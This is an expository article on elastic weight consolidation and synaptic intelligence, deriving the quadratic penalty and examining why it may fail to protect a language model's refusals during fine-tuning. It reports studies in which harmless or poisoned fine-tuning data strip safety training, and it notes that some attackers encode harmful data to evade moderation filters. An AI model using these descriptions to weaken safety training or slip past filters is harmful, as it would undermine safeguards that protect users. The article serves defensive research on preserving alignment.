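# The Quadratic Approximation Behind Elastic Weight Consolidation and Where It Fails Under Targeted Fine-Tuning

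## Forgetting, safety training and who controls fine-tuning

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training a neural network on new tasks while preserving what it learned before. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and Friedemann Zenke and colleagues published a similar method, synaptic intelligence (SI), the same year. Both methods add a training penalty that grows as the network's weights move away from their earlier values, and grows faster for weights that seem to have mattered more. They come from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn from data that change over time. Researchers have since applied them to language models, often to preserve the model's refusal of harmful requests.

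### Weights, loss and forgetting

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ. Most of the language models discussed below have between seven and fourteen billion of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent works out the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step downhill:

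$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this update many times, each time on a small batch of examples.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure starting from the weights of an already trained network, usually with far less data. The loss covers only the new examples, so the network keeps an earlier skill only to the extent that the new updates happen not to disrupt it.

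*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines catastrophic forgetting as the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning rapidly and drastically when they learn something new. People expected some loss from the start, since the best weights for a new task are unlikely to be the best for the old one. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the loss would be mild, because the effects of many small updates on older tasks might mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that it was severe even in simple networks given a little new training. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because people forget much less than these networks did.

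A standard demonstration of forgetting uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The digits are split into five pairs, and a network is trained on one pair after another, then tested on telling all ten apart. In *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (2021), a network trained this way with no protection finished at 19.9 per cent accuracy, roughly what it would score by getting the last two digits right and every other digit wrong. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) reports a similar 19.7 per cent, rising to 90.8 per cent when the training also included stored examples of the earlier digits. The network therefore had enough capacity for all ten digits, and the low score was due to the order of training.

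### How a language model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, which leaves it able to continue harmful text as readily as any other kind. They then train it further to answer ordinary requests and decline dangerous ones. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples of good responses. Two other common methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization, use judgements about which responses are better.

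The dataset for this stage can be small. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 examples. Half were harmful prompts paired with detailed refusals. The other half were harmless prompts that look dangerous because of a keyword or a sensitive subject, and these discourage the model from refusing everything that sounds alarming.

Researchers usually measure the result by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. For a set of harmful prompts H,

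$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}[\text{a judge rates the model's response to } x \text{ unsafe}]$$

so a well-aligned model scores near zero. The judge is normally another language model, and papers differ both in the judge and in the prompts, which makes comparisons between them rough. There is a subtler problem too. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, scored 91,090 responses to harmful prompts in two ways, once with a detector of explicit refusals and once with the safety judge Llama Guard. The scores disagreed on 9,653 of them, and in 92 per cent of the disagreements the response contained no recognisable refusal but the judge still rated it safe. A model can therefore stop refusing without its ASR rising by the same amount.

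### What later training does to refusals

Much of the evidence comes from a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Instead of changing a large weight matrix W directly, LoRA freezes it and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank r is the number of columns of B and rows of A, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers rather than about 16.8 million. LoRA restricts which changes one run can make to W, but not how large those changes can be.

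Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following data set. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. They also tested two versions with extra refusal training, both of which started at an ASR of zero. The ASR rose to 85.7 per cent for the version trained on 256 safety examples and to 59.6 per cent for the one trained on about 10,000. LoRA reduced the effect considerably. The original model's ASR was only 2.4 per cent after 100 examples, though it rose to 44.8 per cent after 5,000.

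Some of the size of those alarming numbers probably reflects the training recipe. Training on the same 100 examples also cut the original model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent. After 5,000 examples the score was 28.0 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. This is catastrophic forgetting, and it suggests that the training was rather aggressive. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, used a lower learning rate and fewer passes over the data. They trained the same Llama model on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, another harmless instruction set, and ASR also rose but by much less, from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent, measured on a different set of harmful prompts.

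The outcome depends less on such choices when the training examples are harmful. Lee and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune six models from four families on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful responses. The models' refusal rates on harmful test prompts fell from more than 90 per cent to between 0 and 6 per cent.

Refusals are easy to lose partly because of ordinary forgetting, since a loss computed on recipes and arithmetic doesn't penalise the model for ceasing to refuse. Another explanation is that particular examples have gradients that happen to push against refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this by picking the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of openly harmful training data. The attack success rate was lower than with random examples, but still passed 52 per cent in every version of the Llama model. Examples that push against refusal therefore make the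 problem worse, but general drift does a good deal of harm without them. Bach and colleagues draw on a third idea, that a model tends to revert towards its pretraining behaviour because pretraining used vastly more data than safety training did.

The model does not seem to forget what is harmful. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples brought ASR back to zero after the 100-example runs. Starting each reply with an apology, without changing the weights, cut the worst-case ASR from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports recovery from a single safe example after training on as many as 1,000 harmful ones. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning disturbs the link between recognising a harmful request and declining it. If that link takes so little training to repair, a small change in the weights may also be enough to break it, which would be a problem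 for any method that limits how far the weights move.

### Safety as an old task

Continual learning already has a vocabulary for this situation. Alssum and colleagues treat refusal training as the first task and the customer's data as the second. Let θ* stand for the anchor weights, meaning the weights at the end of the old task, and δ = θ − θ* for the displacement from them. The aim is to reduce the loss on the new task while keeping the old loss at θ close to its value at θ*. The framing is attractive because three decades of work on forgetting come with it. Much of that work has the same shape, a second term added to the loss:

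$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta)$$

R stands in for the old task, and λ sets how much it counts. With a weight penalty, R grows as the weights move away from their old values, and it grows faster for weights that the method rates as more important. EWC uses a quadratic formula for this. Replay mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training, so R is the loss on those examples. Output matching keeps a copy of the old model and penalizes the new one for responding differently to a chosen set of inputs.

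With weight penalties, the old data can be discarded once the importance of each weight has been computed. But they are less direct than replay and output matching, which depend on what the network does on actual inputs, while a weight penalty depends only on the values of the weights. Van de Ven and colleagues call estimating importance "very hard" because the relation between a deep network's weights and its behaviour is so complicated. On the split-digit test above, EWC and SI both finished at about 20 per cent, no better than a network with no protection, though van de Ven and colleagues note that such methods have done well on easier versions where the network need not tell apart digits from different tasks.

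The analogy between refusals and old digits also has a weakness, because harmful training examples contradict the old task. One set of weights can recognise both a 7 and a 2, but no model can both refuse a request and answer it. Alssum and colleagues likewise say that poisoned data bring conflict as well as forgetting. On harmless data, a good penalty could in principle guide training to weights that work for both tasks. When the data include requests the model should refuse, along with the answers it should not give, the penalty has to stop the model from learning part of the data.

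The gap between the two cases appears in fine-tuning with no protection. Alssum and colleagues used LoRA to train a safety-aligned LLaMA2-7B on SST2, a set of film-review sentences that the model must label as positive or negative. The model's attack success rate (ASR) ended at 6.2 per cent, but it ended at 78.3 per cent when harmful examples made up a tenth of the data. Training on grade-school mathematics problems gave an ASR of 66.0 per cent with clean data and 76.7 per cent with poisoned data, so harmless data does not always have a mild effect.

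### Who writes the loss

A penalty is a term in the training loss, so it restrains a run only if whoever writes the loss includes it. Who controls the run therefore matters at least as much as what the data contains.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a service in which the customer uploads example prompts with the desired outputs and creates a job, and the provider's software does the rest. If the customer's data are harmless, customer and provider both want roughly the same model, one that does the new task and still refuses what it refused before. The provider can add a penalty without asking anyone, and the main risk is that the penalty protects the wrong weights or slows learning of the new task.

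The same service may also receive poisoned data, through carelessness or by design. Alssum and colleagues model this threat, assuming that the provider controls both the safety training and the fine-tuning procedure but not the data users upload. Filtering helps only partly. Toxicity detectors can catch openly harmful examples, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, but they miss benign examples that happen to weaken safety. Some attackers also encode harmful material so that moderation filters don't recognise it. A hostile customer still cannot delete the penalty, but can choose data that push the weights strongly against it.

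The EWC penalty can protect a model's refusals only if whoever runs the fine-tuning includes it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to remove its refusals has no reason to do so, and better importance estimates don't change that. Lee and colleagues describe the same limit for a related defence that freezes selected layers during fine-tuning, which assumes a provider who controls the run and can deny the attacker access to those parameters. A well-meaning developer with the same open weights might still add the penalty, which is useful for avoiding accidental damage to the refusals.

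Control over the loss matters here, rather than ownership of the hardware. Tinker, the service described in Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), runs open-weight models on the company's own machines, but the customer supplies the training code, including the loss. That customer can therefore apply or omit a penalty just as someone with a private cluster can. OpenAI is closing its provider-run service for self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, it stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

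Defenders who expect someone else to control the fine-tuning have to act before it starts. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort defences by whether they act during the original safety training, during fine-tuning or after it. The effects of measures taken during the original safety training remain in the released weights, although Peng and colleagues consider them still vulnerable to later fine-tuning. EWC and SI act during fine-tuning, so they work only if whoever runs it includes them in the loss.

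Even if the provider keeps the penalty in place, the model may stop refusing requests for help with a crime, because the penalty depends on the model's weights and not on its responses. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, moves the weights a long way but doesn't change any output. A much shorter move in another direction might end the refusals.

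## How elastic weight consolidation replaces the old loss with a quadratic

The EWC penalty approximates the old task's loss. A smooth function's values near a point can be estimated from its value, slope and curvature at that point, and EWC estimates the old loss this way around the anchor weights. It then simplifies the formula so that a developer stores only two numbers per weight, its old value and its importance. Each simplification assumes something about where the old training ended or how far the new training will go.

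### From the old loss to the penalty

Write L_old for the loss on the old task, θ* for the anchor weights and δ for the displacement from them. Taylor's theorem gives

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*+\delta) = L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + r(\delta)$$

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the old loss at θ*, and r is a remainder that grows roughly with the cube of the distance from θ*. EWC ignores r, which is reasonable only if δ is small.

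The constant L_old(θ*) doesn't depend on δ, so only the increase in loss above it affects training. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) measures safety degradation in language models the same way, as the increase in loss on safety examples relative to the model before fine-tuning. This separates the damage caused by fine-tuning from the difficulty of the examples.

The next step drops the linear term. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so if the old training ended at one, g = 0 and

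$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*+\delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

EWC then replaces H with the Fisher information matrix, which averages the products of the model's own log-probability gradients:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[u\,u^\top\right],\qquad u = \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y|x)\;\text{ at }\;\theta=\theta^*$$

The inputs x come from the old task and the labels y from the model's own predictions. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), the preprint of the original EWC paper, gives three reasons for using F. F matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, can be computed from first derivatives alone, and is positive semi-definite, so moving away from the anchor can never lower the penalty.

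The match with the second derivative depends on how well the model fits the old data. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the gap. For a classifier, or a language model choosing its next token, the decomposition behind their bound is

$$H = F + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{m}\left(p_{n,m}-y_{n,m}\right)\nabla^2_\theta f_m(x_n)$$

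where f_m is the network's raw score for answer m, p is the probability it gives that answer, and y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. The second part disappears when the predictions match the labels perfectly. If the model still makes errors, H and F can differ.

The full matrix F is too large to store. For a model with seven billion weights, it has about 49 billion billion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number F_i per weight. This assumes that the effects of moving different weights add up. Suppose two weights each have a curvature of 1 and the off-diagonal entry linking them is 0.9. Moving both up by 1 raises the quadratic by 1.9, while moving them by 1 in opposite directions raises it by only 0.1. The diagonal version gives an increase of 1.0 in both cases.

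Adding the result to the new task's loss gives the EWC objective, which van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, writes in the same form:

$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Synaptic intelligence (SI) has the same quadratic form and differs in how it computes the importance of each weight.

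The penalty is called "elastic" because it acts like a set of springs. It pulls each weight back towards its old value with a force of λF_iδ_i, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. When the weights are at their old values, the pull is zero, so the penalty does not affect the first step of new training.

### A two-weight example

Take a network with two weights. The old loss is very sensitive to the first and hardly sensitive to the second:

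$$L_{\text{old}} = \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10\,\delta_1^2 + 0.1\,\delta_2^2\right)$$

The new task depends only on the sum of the two displacements, and its best value is 2:

$$L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\delta_1+\delta_2-2)^2$$

Every point on the line δ₁ + δ₂ = 2 solves the new task. Plain gradient descent from the anchor moves both weights equally and arrives at (1, 1). An equal penalty gives both weights a stiffness of 5.05, the average of 10 and 0.1. The Fisher-weighted penalty, with λ = 1, uses a stiffness of 10 for one weight and 0.1 for the other.

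| Training | δ₁ | δ₂ | New loss | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.05 |
| Equal penalty | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Fisher-weighted penalty | 0.02 | 1.80 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The Fisher-weighted penalty does better than the equal one on both tasks because it lets the second weight change almost freely to fit the new task. Adjusting the strength of the equal penalty doesn't make it match the Fisher-weighted one. An equal penalty weak enough to bring the new loss down to 0.02 lets the old loss rise by 4.18, and one strong enough to limit that rise to 0.16 leaves the new loss at 1.34.

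This is the best possible case for EWC because the old loss is quadratic, its minimum is at the anchor, and the two weights don't interact. The penalised loss therefore equals the sum of the old and new losses, up to a constant.

### Two other readings of the same formula

Kirkpatrick and colleagues justified the penalty with Bayesian statistics. In that view, training finds the most probable weights given the data, and with two data sets Bayes' rule gives

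$$\log p(\theta\,|\,D_{\text{old}},D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}}\,|\,\theta) + \log p(\theta\,|\,D_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant}$$

Everything the old data imply about the weights is in the term p(θ | D_old), the posterior distribution after the old task. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Laplace's method replaces it with a Gaussian centred on θ*, whose width in each direction depends on the curvature there:

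$$p(\theta\,|\,D_{\text{old}}) \approx \mathcal{N}\!\left(\theta^*,\;(N_{\text{old}}F)^{-1}\right)$$

N_old is the number of old examples. An important weight has a narrow Gaussian because the old data closely constrain its value. Taking the negative logarithm gives the EWC penalty, with N_old in place of λ. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) presents the full derivation, including a term for the prior distribution of the weights that EWC omits.

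The Bayesian reading also suggests a value for λ. If both losses are averages over examples, λ should be the ratio of old examples to new ones. For 10,000 safety examples followed by 100 from a customer, that ratio is 100. In practice, researchers tune λ. Huszár notes that with finite data the Laplace approximation tends to understate the uncertainty about the weights, which is a reason to keep λ adjustable.

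The information reading starts from the model's outputs instead. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. For small displacements, the average divergence between the old and new models' outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_{\theta^*+\delta}(\cdot|x)\right)\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

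There is no linear term because the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, at δ = 0. The divergence's second derivative there is exactly F, as *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) shows. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) take this approach in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, drop the off-diagonal terms of F and arrive at the EWC penalty for two tasks.

This argument works at any θ*, whether or not the old training reached a minimum, and it doesn't need F to resemble H. But it shows that the penalty limits changes in the model's outputs, and not all of those changes damage the old task. For example, if a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests, the penalty also discourages it from refusing more.

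Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, derives a close relative of the formula without using curvature. He asks that new training leave the loss on each old example unchanged, approximates each change by its linear term, and averages the squares:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_{n}\left(g_n^\top\delta\right)^2$$

where g_n is the loss gradient on example n. The matrix inside this expression is the empirical Fisher, which uses the labels in the data and which many EWC implementations substitute for F. Squaring again makes an improvement cost as much as an equal deterioration.

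### Permuted digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST. Every task uses the same handwritten digits, but each task shuffles the pixels of all its images in its own fixed random order. The tasks are equally difficult, and the network must learn them one after another without returning to earlier data.

They compared three ways of training a network with two hidden layers of 400 units. Under plain gradient descent, error on the first task rose steeply once training on the second began. An equal penalty on all weights reduced this forgetting considerably but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and kept its performance on the old ones, much as in the two-weight example. They also compared EWC with dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, on a longer sequence of tasks, using early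 stopping and a search over settings for the dropout runs. Dropout alone didn't scale to many tasks, while EWC's error grew only modestly.

They also measured how much different tasks relied on the same weights. When the shuffling affected only an 8-by-8 square in the middle of the image, the important weights overlapped throughout the network. When it affected a 26-by-26 square, nearly the whole image, the early layers used largely separate weights, but the layers near the output still overlapped. The overlap near the output makes sense because the ten possible answers never changed. Keeping the same answers also makes permuted MNIST an easier test than the split-digit one, on which EWC failed.

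In the harder Atari experiment, an agent learned ten video games in random order, returning to some of them several times. The researchers capped the score for each game at 1, which meant human level, so the maximum total was 10. They averaged results over ten sets of games with four random seeds each. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. The agent learned to play several games with EWC, but it didn't match ten separate networks trained on one game each.

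Besides EWC, the agent in that experiment relied on a module for recognising which game it was playing, a few parameters specific to each game and a short-term memory of recent play for each one. The penalty for a game began only after 20 million frames of experience with it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that their importance estimates contributed to the shortfall, and a test that added noise to the weights of an agent playing Breakout supported this.

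They expected the method to work because large networks are overparameterised. Many settings of the weights give the same performance, so some solution to the new task probably lies near the old one. Having many equivalent settings isn't enough to establish this, since many are just copies with hidden units swapped, and those can be far away. Directions in which the old loss is nearly flat are better evidence. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning*, cite findings that most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero near the end of training. Like the second weight in the example, these directions give the network room to learn something new, but they don't help if the new data contradict the old task.

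### Three or more tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to the solutions of both earlier tasks, with two penalties or an equivalent combined one. Huszár showed that this counts the first task twice. The network reached its second solution while already under a penalty for leaving the first, so that solution reflects both tasks. Applying Laplace's method again gives a single penalty centred on the most recent weights, with the importances added together:

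$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i C_i\left(\theta_i-\theta^*_{2,i}\right)^2,\qquad C_i=\lambda_1F_{1,i}+\lambda_2F_{2,i}$$

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the first and second tasks. Storage stays constant regardless of the number of tasks. Huszár notes that tuning λ separately for each task can hide the original version's bias. The correction matters for a provider that fine-tunes the same model repeatedly, but not for one round of fine-tuning after safety training.

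### What the derivation needs

For the penalty to stand in for the old loss, four things must hold:

1. The anchor weights are at a minimum of the old loss, so that g = 0.
2. The Fisher information F is close to the Hessian H.
3. The off-diagonal terms are negligible.
4. The displacement δ is small.

One inequality shows how they contribute to the error. With λ = 1, compare the true gradient of the old loss with the gradient of the penalty. If D is the diagonal matrix of importances and ρ limits how quickly the Hessian changes from place to place, then

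$$\left\|\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*+\delta)-D\,\delta\right\| \;\le\; \|g\| + \|H-D\|\,\|\delta\| + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\|\delta\|^2$$

The middle term of the bound covers both the mismatch between F and H and the missing off-diagonal entries. The middle and last terms shrink as the displacement shrinks, but ‖g‖ does not, so smaller steps can't make up for a poor starting point. *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar bound for a version of the penalty that keeps the linear term, so its bound has no ‖g‖.

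There is good evidence that the missing off-diagonal entries matter. Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme (2025), in *Continual Learning with Quasi-Newton Methods*, started from EWC's diagonal and added estimates of how weights interact. This halved forgetting and improved performance by 8 per cent on average over four benchmarks.

Replay requires none of the four conditions. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) describes EWC as an approximation made at a single point, whereas replay evaluates the old loss on stored examples at the current weights. Replay's accuracy depends on how well those examples represent the old task.

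### When safety training stops short of a minimum

Researchers usually assume that g is close to zero. Yin and colleagues call the gradient at the end of a task "usually small" and say that implementations generally omit the linear term. Lanzillotta and colleagues also think the assumption is mostly accurate, because gradient descent reaches a minimum if it runs long enough. They add that researchers often don't check.

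Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, say that developers almost never train a network to convergence, and that many stop based on performance on separate validation data. They also prove that some networks have no minimum to reach. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel out the overall scale of certain weights, while weight decay, a common extra term in the loss, favours smaller weights. With both in place, shrinking those weights always lowers the total loss slightly without changing any output. Antorán and colleagues studied uncertainty estimates, which became much worse when they ignored this problem, so their results don't measure its effect on forgetting.

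Safety training has a further difficulty, because developers want a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Suppose training does reach a minimum of the combined loss L_safe + L_help. The two gradients then cancel:

$$\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*) = -\nabla L_{\text{help}}(\theta^*)$$

Neither gradient has to be zero. If a customer then fine-tunes on ordinary instructions, training reduces a loss similar to L_help, and at θ* the direction that reduces L_help fastest is also the one that increases L_safe fastest. The customer's data will never exactly match the developer's, but this could explain part of the damage done by harmless data. Treating the whole mixture as the old task would make g zero again, but the penalty would then protect the combined loss, which can stay the same while refusals get worse.

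A model with one weight shows how much the linear term can matter. Let the weight w be the log-odds that the model refuses a harmful request, so the probability of refusal is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and let the safety loss be −log p. At p = 0.9, the slope is −(1 − p) = −0.1. The curvature is p(1 − p) = 0.09, which is also the Fisher information, so F and H are equal here.

If fine-tuning lowers w by 0.5, the probability of refusal falls to 84.5 per cent and the safety loss rises by 0.063. The linear term accounts for 0.050 of this rise and the quadratic term for 0.011. With λ = 1, the penalty includes only the quadratic term. If fine-tuning instead raises w by 0.5, the probability of refusal rises to 93.7 per cent and the safety loss falls by 0.040, but the penalty is still 0.011.

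More safety training doesn't fix this. For a move of size d, the ratio of the linear term to the quadratic one is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,d}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,d^2} = \frac{2}{p\,d}$$

As the model becomes more certain to refuse, the slope and the curvature shrink together. The factor 1 − p cancels from their ratio, so for a move of 0.5 the linear term is still about four times as large as the quadratic one. The weight's importance also falls towards zero, a problem that *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) describes for image classifiers. A real model uses many of its weights for both harmful and harmless requests, so its loss may well have a proper minimum in some directions. But in directions where training only pushes the model to refuse more firmly, the loss keeps flattening without reaching a minimum.

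Direct measurements of the linear term are scarce. Lanzillotta and colleagues made one on a network small enough to compute the entire Hessian. They trained it on five tasks, each with the MNIST digits rotated by a different angle, and tried to predict the rise in old loss. At a very low learning rate, the average rise was 0.30. Predictions from curvature alone were off by 0.26 on average, and adding the linear term reduced the error to 0.15. The results varied a lot, and at a much higher learning rate adding the linear term didn't help. Training at the low rate used the same number of passes through the data, so it may have stopped short of a minimum. If so, it is a fair model of the problem with safety training.

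For language models, the evidence is indirect. *GradShield* (2026) rates each fine-tuning example by whether training on it would move the weights against the gradient of a safety score, measured on the model before fine-tuning. If that gradient were zero, every example would get the same rating and the method would be useless, but the paper reports that it works well. However, GradShield computes the gradient from a single safety example, so its results are weaker evidence about the gradient of the average loss, which is zero at a minimum even if the gradients of individual examples are not.

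The slope doesn't explain all the harm either. Guo and colleagues chose examples whose gradients were unlike those of harmful data, and they found much more harm than a purely linear account would predict, so curvature or larger movements of the weights must also contribute.

The theory of fine-tuning damage often assumes that the loss has no slope at the starting weights. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive the formula ½δᵀFδ for the loss of a safety skill by assuming that the aligned model's responses already match the ideal distribution exactly. They call this assumption idealised and offer a weaker condition, which is that the loss of safety is at least ½δᵀFδ minus a cubic term for every small displacement δ. This condition also rules out a slope. If the safety loss had one, a small enough step downhill would reduce it by an amount proportional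 to the step, but the condition only allows a reduction proportional to the step's cube.

A developer could simply store g and keep the linear term, as Yin and colleagues do in their general formula. It takes one more number per weight. For a weight with importance F_i, this has the same effect as moving the anchor:

$$g_i\delta_i+\tfrac{1}{2}F_i\delta_i^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}F_i\left(\delta_i+\frac{g_i}{F_i}\right)^2+\text{constant}$$

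In the one-weight model, the new anchor would be at log-odds of 3.3 instead of 2.2, so the penalty would pull towards firmer refusal. But when F_i is close to zero, g_i/F_i can be very large, and a small error in the measured slope would move the anchor far outside the region where the approximation holds.

The empirical Fisher gives some protection against the slope without moving the anchor. Because it averages squared changes in the loss on individual examples, the full matrix F̃ limits the average change as well:

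$$|g^\top\delta| \le \sqrt{\delta^\top\tilde F\,\delta}$$

This limit is loose because it grows with the square root of the penalty, so a penalty of 0.005 still allows a linear change of 0.1. Keeping only the diagonal loosens it further, by a factor of up to the square root of the number of weights, which is more than 80,000 for a model with seven billion weights.

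## How the importance of a weight is estimated

Researchers compute the Fisher information for EWC in several ways, partly because Kirkpatrick and colleagues didn't describe their own computation in detail or release their code.

### Versions of the Fisher information

Let u_i(x, y) be the derivative of log p(y|x) with respect to weight i, measured at the anchor weights. The exact version considers every possible label for each of N old examples:

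$$F_i^{\text{exact}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{y}p(y|x_n)\,u_i(x_n,y)^2$$

This requires a separate gradient for every possible label of every example. That is manageable with ten digits, but a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position.

The sampled-label version draws one label ŷ_n from the model's own predictions for each example. It is correct on average but noisy:

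$$F_i^{\text{sampled}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n u_i(x_n,\hat y_n)^2$$

The empirical Fisher takes the label y_n from the data instead. It costs the same, but it doesn't estimate the same quantity, because it ignores every answer except the recorded one:

$$F_i^{\text{emp}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n u_i(x_n,y_n)^2$$

The batched version averages the gradients of b examples and then squares the result. With M batches B,

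$$F_i^{\text{batch}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{B}\Big(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{n\in B}u_i(x_n,y_n)\Big)^2$$

The batched version of the empirical Fisher is popular because PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, normally returns one combined gradient per batch. According to van de Ven, two well-known continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use this version, which probably makes it the most common in the literature. Its weakness is that gradients of opposite sign cancel before they are squared. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1 for some weight, the empirical Fisher is 1 and the batched version is 0.

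Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, worked out the expected size of the batched estimate for randomly drawn batches:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F_i^{\text{batch}}\big]=\frac{1}{b}F_i^{\text{emp}}+\frac{b-1}{b}\,\bar u_i^2$$

where ū_i is the average gradient over the whole data set. Near a minimum ū_i is small, so the estimate is about 1/b of the empirical Fisher. With batches of 128, the penalty strength λ has to be about 128 times larger to have the same effect.

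Van de Ven compared these versions on the split digits (Split MNIST) and on Split CIFAR-10, which similarly divides ten classes of small colour photographs into five pairs. The network had a separate output layer for each task and always received the task label with the image, so the test was much easier than the ten-digit one on which EWC failed. He trained each network 30 times and reported accuracy at the best penalty strength for each version.

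| Version | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10 training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 | 84.91 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples per task | 98.93 | 84.57 | 668 |
| Sampled labels | 99.12 | 83.77 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 | 83.28 | 817 |
| Batched, b = 128 | 99.11 | 83.38 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41 | 69.53 | 627 |

On the digits, the versions did equally well at their best settings, but the batched version needed a penalty strength λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one did. A value of λ copied from another paper may therefore have almost no effect, or may stop the network from learning. On the photographs, the exact version beat the empirical one by 1.6 points. The standard errors were about 0.7 points each, so this is only moderate evidence that the two differ, though the benefit of using some penalty is obvious.

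Van de Ven recommends saving time by using fewer examples before approximating anything else. That advice is hard to follow for a language model, where most of the computation comes from the number of possible labels. Sampling labels is probably the closest practical alternative to computing over all of them.

### Synaptic intelligence

SI computes importance while the network is learning the old task, so it needs no separate pass through the data afterwards. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, start from the fact that a small update changes the loss by roughly the gradient times the change in the weights. Each weight contributes its own part of that product. Adding up one weight's contributions over the whole of training gives

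$$\omega_i=-\int \frac{\partial L_{\text{old}}}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}\,dt\;\approx\;-\sum_t \frac{\partial L_{\text{old}}}{\partial\theta_i}\big[\theta_i(t+1)-\theta_i(t)\big]$$

With exact gradients and very small steps, these contributions add up to the total fall in the loss. SI then divides each one by the square of the weight's total movement during the old task, Δ_i, and puts the result into a quadratic penalty:

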